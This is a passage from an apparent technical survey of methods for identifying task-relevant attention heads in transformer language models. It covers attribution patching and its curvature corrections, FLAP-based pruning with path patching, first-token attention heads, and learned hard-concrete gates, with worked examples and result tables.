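This kind of experiment shows that the low-scoring heads are dispensable as a group, but it doesn't test the high-scoring heads, some of which may be unnecessary too. The formula can produce such false positives because it averages absolute values. A head that lowers the loss on half the examples and raises it equally on the other half gets a high score, even though removing it wouldn't change the average loss. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial for pruning, since without it such contributions cancel and the head appears to have no effect.

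*Self-Attention Attribution* (Hao, Dong and colleagues, 2020) replaced the single gradient with the average of 20 gradients, taken while scaling a layer's attention weights up from zero to their normal values. With only 10% of BERT's heads left, this score gave about 60% accuracy on the same sentence task, compared with about 40% for the single-gradient score and 33% for guessing. A gradient at one point evidently misses some of what happens as the weights are reduced to zero.

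### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, applied the same idea to activation patching, which remains the standard that the estimates have to match. From here on, let $M(a)$ be the score on one prompt, such as the logit difference, as a function of one head's output $a$, with everything else about the prompt fixed. Patching changes $a$ to $a + \delta$, where $\delta$ is the difference between the head's outputs on the two prompts. The Taylor expansion of the true effect is

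$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a) = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \ldots$$

where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Attribution patching keeps the first term only:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta$$

Setting $\delta = -a$ turns this into an estimate of the effect of zero ablation. If $M$ is the loss, averaging the absolute value of this estimate over examples gives Michel and colleagues' score.

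The method needs a forward pass on each of the two prompts and a backward pass on the prompt that receives the patch. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the method takes about four forward passes' worth of compute, however many heads there are. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, and patching each of them at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes, which is how Nanda arrives at a 30,000-fold speedup. If each patch covers all positions of a head, the speedup by the same arithmetic is only 300-fold for GPT-2 XL and 36-fold for GPT-2 small.

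Nanda recommends using the method for screening, then checking the top of the list with real patches. He reports that it works decently for small changes, such as one head's output, but badly for the whole residual stream. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) compared the method with real patching on a model that handles images as well as text and found largely the same top heads, which supports the claim about small changes.

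The choice of score can matter more than the approximation. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied words such as pronouns, whose correct translation depends on an earlier sentence. They forced one head at a time to put 99% of its attention on a chosen link, for example from a pronoun to the noun it refers to, and recorded which changes raised accuracy. They then measured how well gradients with respect to the attention weights predicted these results, using average precision, which is 1 if the changes that raised accuracy all rank above the rest.

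When Maka and colleagues ranked heads by the gradient of the right word's log-probability, average precision was below 0.04 in six of seven settings and 0.36 in the seventh. A change that makes the right pronoun more probable may also make the wrong one more probable, which does not improve accuracy. They then tried a score that compares the right word with the most probable wrong one and ignores examples the model already gets right by a clear margin. This raised average precision to between 0.45 and 0.68. Even these rankings contain many false positives, so Maka and colleagues still ran the real intervention, but only on the top candidates, which saved more than 96% of the computation.

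### Two worked examples

Even functions of a single number can produce both kinds of error, as two examples show. In the first, $M(a) = a - a^2$ and the patch moves $a$ from 0 to 1. The score is 0 at both ends, so the true effect is 0. But the slope at 0 is 1, so the estimate is $1 \times 1 = 1$, a false positive. The second derivative is −2 everywhere, so the second-order term is $\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-2)\times 1^2 = -1$. Adding it brings the estimate to exactly 0, because the function has no higher-order terms.

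In the second example, $M$ is the sigmoid $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ and the patch moves $a$ from 6 to −2. A softmax over two tokens is a sigmoid of the difference between their scores, so this patch corresponds to a head's attention to one token falling from 0.998 to 0.12. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the first-order estimate is $-8 \times 0.0025 = -0.02$. The true effect is −0.88, which makes this a false negative. The second derivative at 6 is also about −0.0025, so the second-order term adds $\tfrac{1}{2}\times(-0.0025)\times 64 \approx -0.08$, which brings the estimate to only −0.10.

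| | $a - a^2$, from 0 to 1 | Sigmoid, from 6 to −2 |
|---|---|---|
| True effect | 0 | −0.88 |
| Gradient estimate | 1 | −0.02 |
| With the second-order term | 0 | −0.10 |
| Five shorter second-order steps | 0 | −0.92 |

The sigmoid is nearly flat at 6, so a local expansion there contains little information about the steep part around 0. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small attention weight $\alpha$ becomes large only after its score has changed by about $\log(1/\alpha)$. In the example, the other token starts with a weight of 0.0025, so its score must change by $\log(1/0.0025)$, or about 6, to reach the steep part.

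The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the direction of the patch. For a patch from −2 to 6, the slope at the starting point is 0.105 and the estimate is 0.84, close to the true 0.88. The same pair of prompts can therefore give a false negative in one direction and a good estimate in the other.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

The sigmoid example is a simplified version of a failure that *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports in Pythia, a family of open research models, at sizes up to 12 billion parameters. The paper treats the query, key, value and output of each head at each position as separate nodes, and compares the rank of each node's estimated effect with the rank of its true effect. Many queries and keys with large true effects had estimates that ranked far too low. This often happened when the patch moved a lot of attention from one token to another,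 as happens when an attention weight starts out saturated, meaning so close to 0 or 1 that its gradient almost vanishes.

Their fix is to compute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what comes afterwards. If patching a query changes its attention weights from $A$ to $A'$, the new estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_{\text{query}} = (A' - A)\cdot\frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

and for a key they add up the same expression over all the queries that can attend to it. In the sigmoid example this gives −0.88 exactly. Doing it for all queries and keys costs less than two forward passes. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) writes out a cruder remedy, in which the backward pass uses a flatter softmax, with all scores divided by 2. That would raise the estimate in the example from −0.02 to −0.18, so it helps but leaves most of the effect out.

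The second failure can occur outside flat regions, when a head's direct effect on the score and its indirect effect through later layers nearly cancel. Suppose the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.8, for a total of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by a quarter, the estimated total is $1.0 - 1.0 = 0$ and the head is left off the list.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer. They call this GradDrop. If $\hat\Delta_\ell$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked, the final score is

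$$\hat c = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat\Delta_\ell\big|\right]$$

Blocking a layer that carries part of the indirect effect breaks the cancellation, and summing absolute values keeps it from returning. The evidence that cancellation was the problem is weak. In the three neurons that GradDrop helped most clearly, the direct effect was 5.35 times the total effect, 12.2 times the total, and zero. The first two fit the explanation, but the third has no direct effect to cancel. The formula probably also creates some false positives, because a head whose effects really cancel will get a high score. Cancellation tends to depend on the prompt, so GradDrop helps less when estimates are averaged over many prompts. In that case, Kramár and colleagues recommend using only the query and key fix for attention nodes.

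Both fixes can still miss important nodes, so Kramár and colleagues also put an upper limit on the effect of any node they missed. They set aside the 1,024 highest-ranked nodes and patched random subsets of the rest. If effects roughly add up, a node's effect is about the average result of the subsets that contain it minus the average result of those that do not. They then use a t-test for each node to find how large an effect they can rule out. The limit for the whole group is the smallest size that they can rule out for every node in it, at a confidence level of 90, 99 or 99.9%. This limit applies to effects averaged over the prompts, so it could miss a node that matters only for one particular name, and they did see a few of those. It also covers only effects that single patches would find, so it can miss heads that have a backup.

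All this work addresses false negatives. Kramár and colleagues did not measure how common false positives are, because they patch the top nodes one by one anyway, which removes them. Nanda makes the same argument. It holds if the researcher does the patching, but pruning by a gradient score omits that step, as do studies that publish the gradient ranking without checking it.

### Adding the curvature

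Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors themselves and tried to correct them. Subtracting the estimate from the Taylor expansion leaves the error

$$E = \Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \Phi(\delta), \qquad |\Phi(\delta)| \le \frac{L_3\,\|\delta\|^3}{6}$$

where $L_3$ limits how fast the curvature changes along the way from $a$ to $a+\delta$. If $\Phi$ is small, adding the quadratic term to the estimate removes most of the error.

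A curvature correction has to use the curvature of the whole remaining network. In MLP neurons, Zhang and Wang found that this was 2 to 66 times the curvature of the neuron's own activation function, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Correcting with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%, worse than no correction. The query and key fix has a similar limitation. It recomputes the softmax of the head that receives the patch, but that head's output also affects the softmaxes of later heads, where the estimate still relies on gradients.

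The correction can be computed without building $H$, which would be very large for a whole network. A first backward pass gives the gradient $\nabla M$. Its dot product with the fixed vector $\delta$ is a single number, and a second backward pass from that number gives the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. The correction is half the dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$, or $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$.

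For large patches a single correction can overshoot, so the multi-step form splits the patch into $K$ equal parts and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each, with $a_k = a + \tfrac{k}{K}\delta$:

$$\hat\Delta_K = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\left[\nabla M(a_k)\cdot\frac{\delta}{K} + \frac{1}{2K^2}\,\delta^\top H(a_k)\,\delta\right]$$

The limit on the remaining error shrinks with $1/K^2$, so doubling the number of steps divides it by four.

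The next table gives the errors for some of the 14 combinations of model and task that Zhang and Wang tested. Each figure is the average error on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes statements of fact. In the greater-than task, it reads a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should complete the second year so that it is later than the first.

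| Model and task | Gradient only | One correction | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 18.07% | 12.00% | 2.97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.78% | 8.42% | 3.54% |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.34% | 47.48% | 18.03% |
| GPT-2 small, greater-than | 44.06% | 33.80% | 23.33% |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual | 51.71% | 43.16% | 40.66% |
| Pythia-410M, factual | 68.65% | 65.58% | 64.41% |

The estimates are worst for these heads, which matter most. Across all heads, the median error is only about 4 to 7% of the head's own effect, even without a correction. On IOI, five steps remove most of the error in GPT-2 small and Llama. In Pythia-410M, the name swap changes the heads' outputs so much that one correction more than doubles the error, and five steps are only slightly better than no correction.

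Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients, which average the gradient at several points along the patch and should converge on the exact effect as the number of points grows. With ten points, the errors in the factual results were still 40.57% for Gemma and 63.91% for Pythia, almost the same as after five second-order steps. Because the two methods handle curvature differently, their similar errors suggest that something besides ordinary curvature is responsible, perhaps a very abrupt change along the path or a mismatch between what the estimates and the patches measure.

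### From wrong sizes to wrong selections

An error in a head's estimated effect changes which heads are selected only if it moves the head across the cutoff. On IOI in GPT-2 small, head 4.11, which is part of Wang and colleagues' circuit, had a true effect of 0.765 and an estimate of 0.174. It ranked 7th by true effect and 27th by estimate, so a list of 26 heads, the size of the circuit, would exclude it. One correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The 26 heads with the highest uncorrected estimates included all of the true top 26 except head 4.11, which the correction added.

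Gradient estimates rank heads much less accurately on other tasks than on IOI, the task most papers start with, at least when the ranking comes from a single prompt. Zhang and Wang measured what share of the top five heads by estimate were also in the true top five. The average was 87.6% for IOI in GPT-2 small, 46.2% for factual prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and 31.3% for factual prompts in Pythia-410M, where more than three of the five selected heads were false positives on average. On the greater-than task in GPT-2 small, 49.1% of the top 20 were correct, and five correction steps raised this only to 53.8%.

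Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score that warns of a bad estimate before anyone runs a patch:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^\top H\,\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

This is the size of the quadratic term relative to the estimate. A value near 0 means curvature hardly matters, and a value around 1 means it could cancel the estimate or reverse its sign. It is 1 in the first worked example and about 4 in the second, so it is a clear warning about the sigmoid even though the correction itself is far too small. For head 4.11, it is 1.32.

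Zhang and Wang tested a score threshold of 0.3 on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, flagging those above it as likely to be off by more than 50%. The threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by that much, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were off by more than 50%, as were about 3% of the unflagged ones. A low score is therefore good evidence that an estimate is usable, while a high score is mostly a reason to measure the head's effect with a real patch. The score is useful for deciding where to patch, but it still requires computing the correction, since its numerator is twice the correction.

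### Spending a few exact measurements

Actually patching a head also takes less computation than correcting its gradient estimate individually. By Zhang and Wang's count, one correction step takes two backward passes per head and five steps take ten, whereas patching the head takes one forward pass and leaves no approximation error. Two backward passes can correct the estimates for all heads together, but the result then includes a term for every pair of heads, which is not part of either head's separate effect.

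The follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), reports that one Hessian-vector product for the heads of Qwen3-8B took about as long as 15 exact patches. In a layer of Gemma-2-9B, applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons on IOI took 169 seconds, while exactly patching all 14,336 neurons took 125 seconds, so there is no reason to use the multi-step correction in that setting.

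The follow-up instead uses a small number of exact patches to measure the errors in the estimates. On a single prompt, the estimates for many components err in the same direction. Zhang and colleagues patched 64 neurons, chosen to cover both small and large estimates, and added the median error for those neurons to every estimate they had not checked. They used another 192 patches to check the largest estimates. On Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same amount of time to check only the largest estimates.

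For attention heads, Zhang and colleagues corrected the estimates using errors that recur from prompt to prompt. Averaging over more prompts does not remove such errors, so a head can keep a wrong score however large the dataset is. They took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated each measured head's average error, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual completion, this cut the error by 75 to 79% in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. But on IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error by 52%. They attribute this to measuring heads on prompts where their estimates were large, because a head's errors on those prompts were not typical of its errors elsewhere.

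Where the correction helped, it justified its extra computation only in analyses of at least roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. In shorter analyses, patching the heads with the largest estimates worked better. Even where the correction made estimates of the average effects much more accurate, Zhang and colleagues could not establish that it helped find the ten heads with the largest effects.

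## Pruning by weight and activation scores

Gradient estimates need a backward pass, which takes more memory than running the model. Many pruning methods skip this pass and rank every head after a single forward pass over some sample text. An, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced one such method, FLAP, in *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models*. It prunes a 7-billion-parameter model in three to five minutes on a single graphics card. Because a circuit is a small part of a network that accounts for most of its performance on a task, Andersen and colleagues tested whether FLAP could find one.

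Compression should change the model's output on ordinary text as little as possible, so a head that slightly improves every prediction is more worth keeping than one that matters only for a rare task. Someone looking for the heads behind that task wants to keep the second head and exclude the first.

In *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling*, Liu and Liu (2025) used FLAP to remove a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 56.4% on trivia questions, but from 49.7% to 0.8% on GSM8K mathematics problems. Liu and Liu argue that scores like FLAP's are too inaccurate to identify the redundant heads. The result shows that a task can depend heavily on heads with low scores, but it doesn't prove that the removed heads were specific to mathematics. A worked solution is much longer than a trivia answer, so a general loss of quality has more chances to cause an error.

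The text used to compute the scores also affects the results. An and colleagues pruned two copies of LLaMA-7B by half, one with scores from web text and the other with scores from Wikipedia. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks differed by only two points, but accuracy on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a passage, was 52.1% with web text and 43.7% with Wikipedia. Andersen and colleagues therefore compute the scores on prompts from the task itself.

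### FLAP's score

FLAP looks at the vector that enters a layer's output matrix $W_O$, which is the outputs of all the heads stacked into one column. Each entry is a channel, and a head in GPT-2 small has 64 of them. Let $x_j$ be the value of channel $j$ and $w_j$ the column of $W_O$ that multiplies it. Replacing the channel with its average $\bar x_j$ changes the layer's output by $w_j(x_j - \bar x_j)$. The average squared size of this change is the channel's score:

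$$S_j = \mathrm{Var}(x_j)\,\|w_j\|^2$$

A channel scores highly if its value fluctuates a lot and the weights pass the fluctuation on to the residual stream. From there, FLAP goes from channels to heads:

1. Run the model on the sample text, record each channel's mean and variance, and compute $S_j$.
2. Standardise the scores within each layer, by subtracting the layer's mean score and dividing by its standard deviation. Raw scores differ too much between layers to compare directly.
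3. Add up the standardised scores of each head's channels.
4. Rank the heads of all layers together and remove those with the lowest scores.
5. Add the constant $w_j \bar x_j$ to the layer's output for every removed channel.

The last step turns the removal into a mean ablation. Andersen and colleagues skip this step because they only want the ranking. To test a set of heads, they replace every other head's output with its output on corrupted prompts and measure what percentage of the logit difference remains.

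Steps 2 and 3 can both create false positives. Adding up channels ignores how they combine. If two channels of a head always cancel each other in the residual stream, both count in full even though together they add nothing to it. Standardising makes every score relative to the layer. In a layer where no head does much, the most active heads still score above average and can outrank useful heads in a more active layer.

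The bigger limitation is that FLAP's calculation stops at the layer's output and ignores what later layers do with the change, so a large fluctuation counts the same whether or not it affects the answer. The calculation also averages over all token positions, which lowers the scores of heads that act at only one. Suppose two heads have one channel each and equal weights, and the prompt has 20 tokens. A general head writes +1 at half of the positions and −1 at the other half, so its variance is 1. A task head writes 3 at the final position, where the model gives its answer, and 0 everywhere else, so its mean is 0.15 and its variance is $9/20 - 0.15^2 \approx 0.43$. FLAP ranks the general head higher, even if the answer depends entirely on the task head.

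### Scoring the difference between two prompts

Andersen and colleagues' modified version, Contrastive-FLAP, scores each weight by how much its input differs between clean and corrupted prompts:

$$\tilde S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|\cdot\|x_j^{\text{clean}} - x_j^{\text{corrupted}}\|_2$$

In the example above, the general head now scores 0 if its output is the same on both prompts. The task head scores 3 times its weight if it outputs nothing on the corrupted prompt. Despite its name, the formula contains no variance. It has the same form as Wanda, an older pruning score that multiplies the size of a weight by the size of its input.

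The paper's pseudocode describes a different calculation from the formula. It computes an ordinary FLAP score on each set of prompts and takes the difference between the two. A name mover that copies "Mary" on one prompt and "Alex" on the other produces different outputs, so the formula gives it a high score. But its output may fluctuate equally on both sets of prompts, and the pseudocode would then give it a score near zero. On IOI, Contrastive-FLAP found heads of every type in the circuit, including name movers, which fits the formula better than the pseudocode.

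Under either definition, a head that behaves similarly on both prompts gets a low score, even if the task depends on it. Andersen and colleagues give previous-token heads as an example, but this is only partly right. The score uses a head's output, which differs between the prompts if the head carries forward a name that was changed. The heads most likely to be missed are those that carry information the two prompts share.

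GPT-2 small probably has such a head for the pronoun task. The model completes "So Emily is such a good friend, isn't" with "she", and the corrupted prompt replaces "So Emily" with "That person". Contrastive-FLAP kept 29 heads, including four of the five in the reference set, but those 29 restored only 32% of the logit difference. Adding the heads that ordinary FLAP had selected brought in the fifth reference head and 18 others, and raised the share restored to 69%. Some of those 18 may also have contributed to the increase.

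On most tasks, the contrastive score nevertheless keeps reference heads longer as pruning proceeds. Andersen and colleagues measured what share of GPT-2 small's heads each method could remove before half of the reference heads were gone. For pronouns, the share was 70% with FLAP and 81% with Contrastive-FLAP. The contrastive version also did better on three other tasks, but slightly worse on IOI, at 90% against FLAP's 92%. The methods differed most in when they removed the first reference head on the induction task, where the model completes a name that appeared earlier. FLAP removed one after cutting 13% of all heads, and Contrastive-FLAP after cutting 57%.

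### Cliff points and Accelerated Path Patching

To choose a cutoff in the ranking, Andersen and colleagues remove heads starting from the lowest-ranked and look for a sudden drop in performance, which they call a cliff point. The drop suggests that they have just removed a head the task needs, so they stop before it. They consider three cutoffs for each score: the first drop after 60% of heads are removed, the largest drop after 60%, and a fixed cutoff at 75%.

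This procedure explains much of the excess in the selected sets. If one needed head has a low score, stopping before its removal also keeps every unneeded head ranked above it. The fixed cut instead removes too many heads. In Qwen2.5-7B, FLAP kept about a quarter of the heads on four of the five tasks, and those heads restored only 2 to 36% of the logit difference, so the cut was well past the point where performance collapsed.

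Andersen and colleagues conclude that pruning cannot replace path patching, but they use it to narrow the search. Their method, Accelerated Path Patching (APP), has four steps:

1. Select a set of heads with FLAP and a cliff point.
2. Select another set with Contrastive-FLAP and a cliff point.
3. Merge them, keeping any head that appears in either set. The cutoffs are the combination with the best balance of size and performance.
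4. Run automatic path patching on the merged set only.

Automatic path patching keeps a head if its effect on a receiving component differs from the average by a chosen number of standard deviations. It skips a receiving component unless at least one head affects it by a minimum amount. Across four models and five tasks, the merged sets left out 56 to 74% of all heads. Path patching on the remaining heads took 2.5 to 14.9 times less computation than on the whole model, because there were fewer heads to test and fewer receivers to test them against.

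### The errors in GPT-2 small

Andersen and colleagues score these sets against the heads that automatic path patching finds in the whole model. It finds 21 heads for IOI and eight for the greater-than task. Their published set sizes and recall figures give the full count of errors at each stage. The four middle columns add up to the model's 144 heads.

| Task and stage | Rightly kept | Wrongly kept | Wrongly removed | Rightly removed | Precision | Recall | Logit difference restored |
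|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, FLAP | 17 | 32 | 4 | 91 | 35% | 81% | 94% |
| IOI, Contrastive-FLAP | 16 | 6 | 5 | 117 | 73% | 76% | 67% |
| IOI, merged | 19 | 35 | 2 | 88 | 35% | 90% | 93% |
| IOI, after path patching | 18 | 1 | 3 | 122 | 95% | 86% | 82% |
| Greater-than, FLAP | 3 | 13 | 5 | 123 | 19% | 38% | 8% |
| Greater-than, Contrastive-FLAP | 7 | 24 | 1 | 112 | 23% | 88% | 69% |
| Greater-than, merged | 7 | 30 | 1 | 106 | 19% | 88% | 73% |
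| Greater-than, after path patching | 7 | 11 | 1 | 125 | 39% | 88% | 77% |

On IOI, merging increases recall but does not improve precision, since 35 of the 54 merged heads are outside the reference set. The set sizes imply that the two scores overlap on 17 heads, 14 of which are in the reference set. Only three of the 32 heads that FLAP alone selected are in the reference set. Selection by both scores is therefore much better evidence than a high FLAP score alone, but relying on it would have missed a third of the reference heads.

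Path patching then removed 34 of the 35 false positives and one correct head. The final 19 heads restore 82% of the logit difference, compared with 97% for the 21 reference heads. Two of the three missing reference heads had been removed before path patching started, and no later step could add them back.

On the greater-than task, 11 of the final 18 heads are still outside the reference set, probably in many cases because the final set was selected with looser thresholds. Andersen and colleagues chose the smallest circuit that restored at least 75% of the logit difference. With a minimum effect of 0.01, path patching on the merged set kept only eight heads, which restored 69%. They had to lower the minimum to 0.001 to reach their target, which added ten more heads. On the whole model, the same looser settings select 90 heads instead of eight. Some of the 11 heads would therefore count as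 correct if both sets had been selected with the same settings.

### Larger models

GPT-2 small doesn't need a shortcut, so the larger models, which have between 336 and 784 heads, are a more relevant test. The next table gives the number of heads at each stage and, in brackets, how many of them are in the reference set.

| Model and task | Reference set | Merged set | After path patching | Final precision | Final recall |
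|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large, IOI | 193 | 220 (103) | 92 (92) | 100% | 48% |
| GPT-2 large, greater-than | 27 | 237 (23) | 23 (21) | 91% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, IOI | 62 | 114 (42) | 36 (35) | 97% | 56% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, greater-than | 20 | 138 (19) | 28 (16) | 57% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, greater-than | 34 | 232 (23) | 62 (23) | 37% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 125 | 317 (77) | 126 (60) | 48% | 48% |

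The most serious losses happen during pruning. In GPT-2 large, the merged set for IOI was missing 90 of the 193 reference heads before path patching. Path patching selected only correct heads, but the final circuit restored 68% of the logit difference, compared with 93% for the reference set. On the greater-than task in Qwen2.5-7B, pruning lost 11 reference heads and path patching lost none.

Low precision is harder to interpret. For pronouns in Qwen2.5-7B, 66 of the final 126 heads are outside the reference set. But the final set restored 77% of the logit difference, compared with 69% for the reference set, so some of the 66 presumably help with the task.

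The paper also uses different reference sets for some results before and after path patching. In the docstring task, the model fills in the next argument name in the description of a Python function. For this task in GPT-2 small, the reference set has 46 heads when the paper evaluates pruning and 36 when it evaluates the final circuit. Raising one threshold from 1 to 1.5 standard deviations removed the other ten heads and lowered performance from 65% to 60%. The corresponding set sizes are 122 and 95 in GPT-2 large, and 150 and 101 in Qwen2.5-7B. For IOI in Qwen2.5-7B, they are 221 and 121. Because the sets differ, readers cannot calculate how many correct heads path patching lost in these four cases. The final results for IOI in Qwen2.5-7B are also internally inconsistent, since the recall implies 90 correct heads and the precision implies 73.

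### Heads that attend mainly to the first token

Many heads in large models spend most of their attention on the first token, often a meaningless marker for the beginning of the text. Because attention weights add up to one, a head with nothing relevant to attend to must still assign them to some token. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, scored heads by the average share of attention they give to the first token, then removed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, although a few such heads in Llama's early layers did matter.

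If these heads are dispensable, a good pruning score should remove them, and in principle FLAP's does. The first token can attend only to itself, so its value vector is the same whatever text follows. A head that attends only to this token therefore writes the same vector at every position of every prompt. Its output has zero variance and does not differ between clean and corrupted prompts. Wanda uses the size of the output instead of its variance, so it can give a high score to a head that always writes the same large vector.

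Sok and colleagues did not test FLAP's own score, but they compared their ranking with whole-head versions of Wanda and of magnitude pruning, which uses only the size of the weights. The heads Wanda removed overlapped by 0.22 to 0.45 with those that had the highest first-token scores, where overlap is the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists are equally long, Wanda kept 38% to 64% of the heads that the first-token ranking would remove. Magnitude pruning had overlaps of 0.10 to 0.13, so under the same assumption it kept about four fifths of those heads.

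Many of those heads are probably false positives. At 25% pruning in Llama-3.1-8B, Sok and colleagues' ranking kept average accuracy on eight benchmarks at 63.1%, compared with 57.2% for Wanda and 40.3% for magnitude pruning. The intact model scored 67.3%. But the model pruned with Wanda was much better at predicting ordinary text, with a perplexity of 10.8, compared with 20.6 for Sok and colleagues' ranking (lower is better). At least some of the first-token heads must contribute to general prediction, even if multiple-choice accuracy doesn't measure it.

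Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, found more direct exceptions in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text. They tested whether sounds mislead the model about what a video shows. Removing a head with a first-token score of 0.78 lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing one with a score of 0.76 raised it by 0.9 points. A high score alone therefore isn't enough to call a head redundant. It is unclear how common such exceptions are, because they list only six heads, which they picked to show both outcomes.

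Averaging over positions can hide a head like the one in the 20-token example. Such a head might attend to the first token at 19 positions, where its function isn't needed, and then move a name at the twentieth. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) considers scores that measure a head's output more directly. One of them divides the average length of the head's output vector by the average for the layer. This score doesn't rely on the attention pattern, but it also averages over positions, so it could still miss that head.

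*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) argues that collapsed heads should be called dormant rather than redundant, because a few minutes of retraining can make them useful. This is a reason to keep them in a model that will be trained further, but it does not make them task-relevant in the current model.

### Pruning as a first filter

Pruning is most useful when a more exact test follows. The cutoff should be loose, because the later test can remove false positives but cannot recover heads that have already been pruned. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* provides similar evidence for a different filter, attribution patching, which narrows the search before learned masks are used to select the circuit. This combination is 46% faster than the baseline methods. On IOI, it kept S-inhibition heads that attribution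 patching alone removes when pruning to a small circuit.

A quick way to check the discarded heads is to give all of them their corrupted outputs at once and see whether the model can still do the task. But this check can miss many relevant heads. The merged set for IOI in GPT-2 large restored 87% of the logit difference with barely half of the reference heads. That may be enough for someone who wants any small set of heads that does the task, but someone who wants a complete list should also patch a random sample of the discarded heads individually to estimate how many relevant ones the filter missed.

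It is less clear whether pruning scores are the best filter. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the 26 heads with Zhang and Wang's highest gradient estimates included 25 of the 26 heads with the largest true effects, while the merged pruning set needed 54 heads to include 19 of its 21 target heads. The two studies define the right answer differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests trying gradients first if there is enough memory for a backward pass. Otherwise, pruning scores are a reasonable alternative, as long as the final selection uses path patching or another exact test.

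## Learned gates on heads

Gradient estimates and pruning scores rate each head separately, and researchers then choose a cutoff to select a set of heads. Learned gates select the set directly. Each head's output is multiplied by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1, in the same place as Michel and colleagues' mask, but the gate is adjusted during training instead of only being used to measure how sensitive the loss is to it. Because training adjusts all the gates at once, it can account for heads that duplicate each other. However, each head's gate then depends on which other gates are open, which causes several of the errors below.

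### The penalty and the hard-concrete gate

A gate has one value for all prompts. Training minimises the task loss plus a charge for every head that stays on:

$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(g) + \lambda \sum_h \mathbf{1}[g_h \neq 0]$$

The sum is the L0 penalty, which counts the nonzero gates. At the best solution, a head stays on only if closing its gate while leaving the others unchanged would raise the task loss by more than $\lambda$.

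Gradient descent cannot use this count, because it jumps at zero and is flat everywhere else. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, solved this with random gates. They used the hard-concrete distribution, which Louizos and colleagues had designed for pruning individual weights. Each head has one learned parameter, $\log\alpha_h$. At each training step, the program draws a random number $u$ between 0 and 1 and computes

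$$s = \sigma\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha_h}{\beta}\right), \qquad g_h = \min\big(1, \max(0,\ s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma)\big)$$

The first formula gives a number between 0 and 1. The second stretches that range to run from $\gamma$, slightly below 0, to $\zeta$, slightly above 1, and then cuts off both ends. The gate is therefore often exactly 0 or exactly 1. The constant $\beta$ controls how often it falls in between. The probability that the gate is not zero is a smooth function of $\log\alpha_h$, so it can replace the count in the penalty:

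$$P(g_h \neq 0) = \sigma\left(\log\alpha_h - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

With $\gamma = -0.1$, $\zeta = 1.1$ and $\beta = 2/3$, the probabilities are:

| $\log\alpha_h$ | Exactly 0 | In between | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| −1 | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| 0 | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| 3 | 1% | 19% | 80% |

After training, each gate must be rounded to 0 or 1, and the rounding rule can affect which heads are kept. Voita and colleagues choose whichever of the two values is more probable. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) keeps a head if its gate is more likely than not to be nonzero. At $\log\alpha_h = -1$, the first rule removes the head and the second keeps it, although its gate was fully open in only 7% of training steps. The rules agree if the gates end up near 0 or 1, as they did in Voita and colleagues'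 experiments.

### A translation model in 2019

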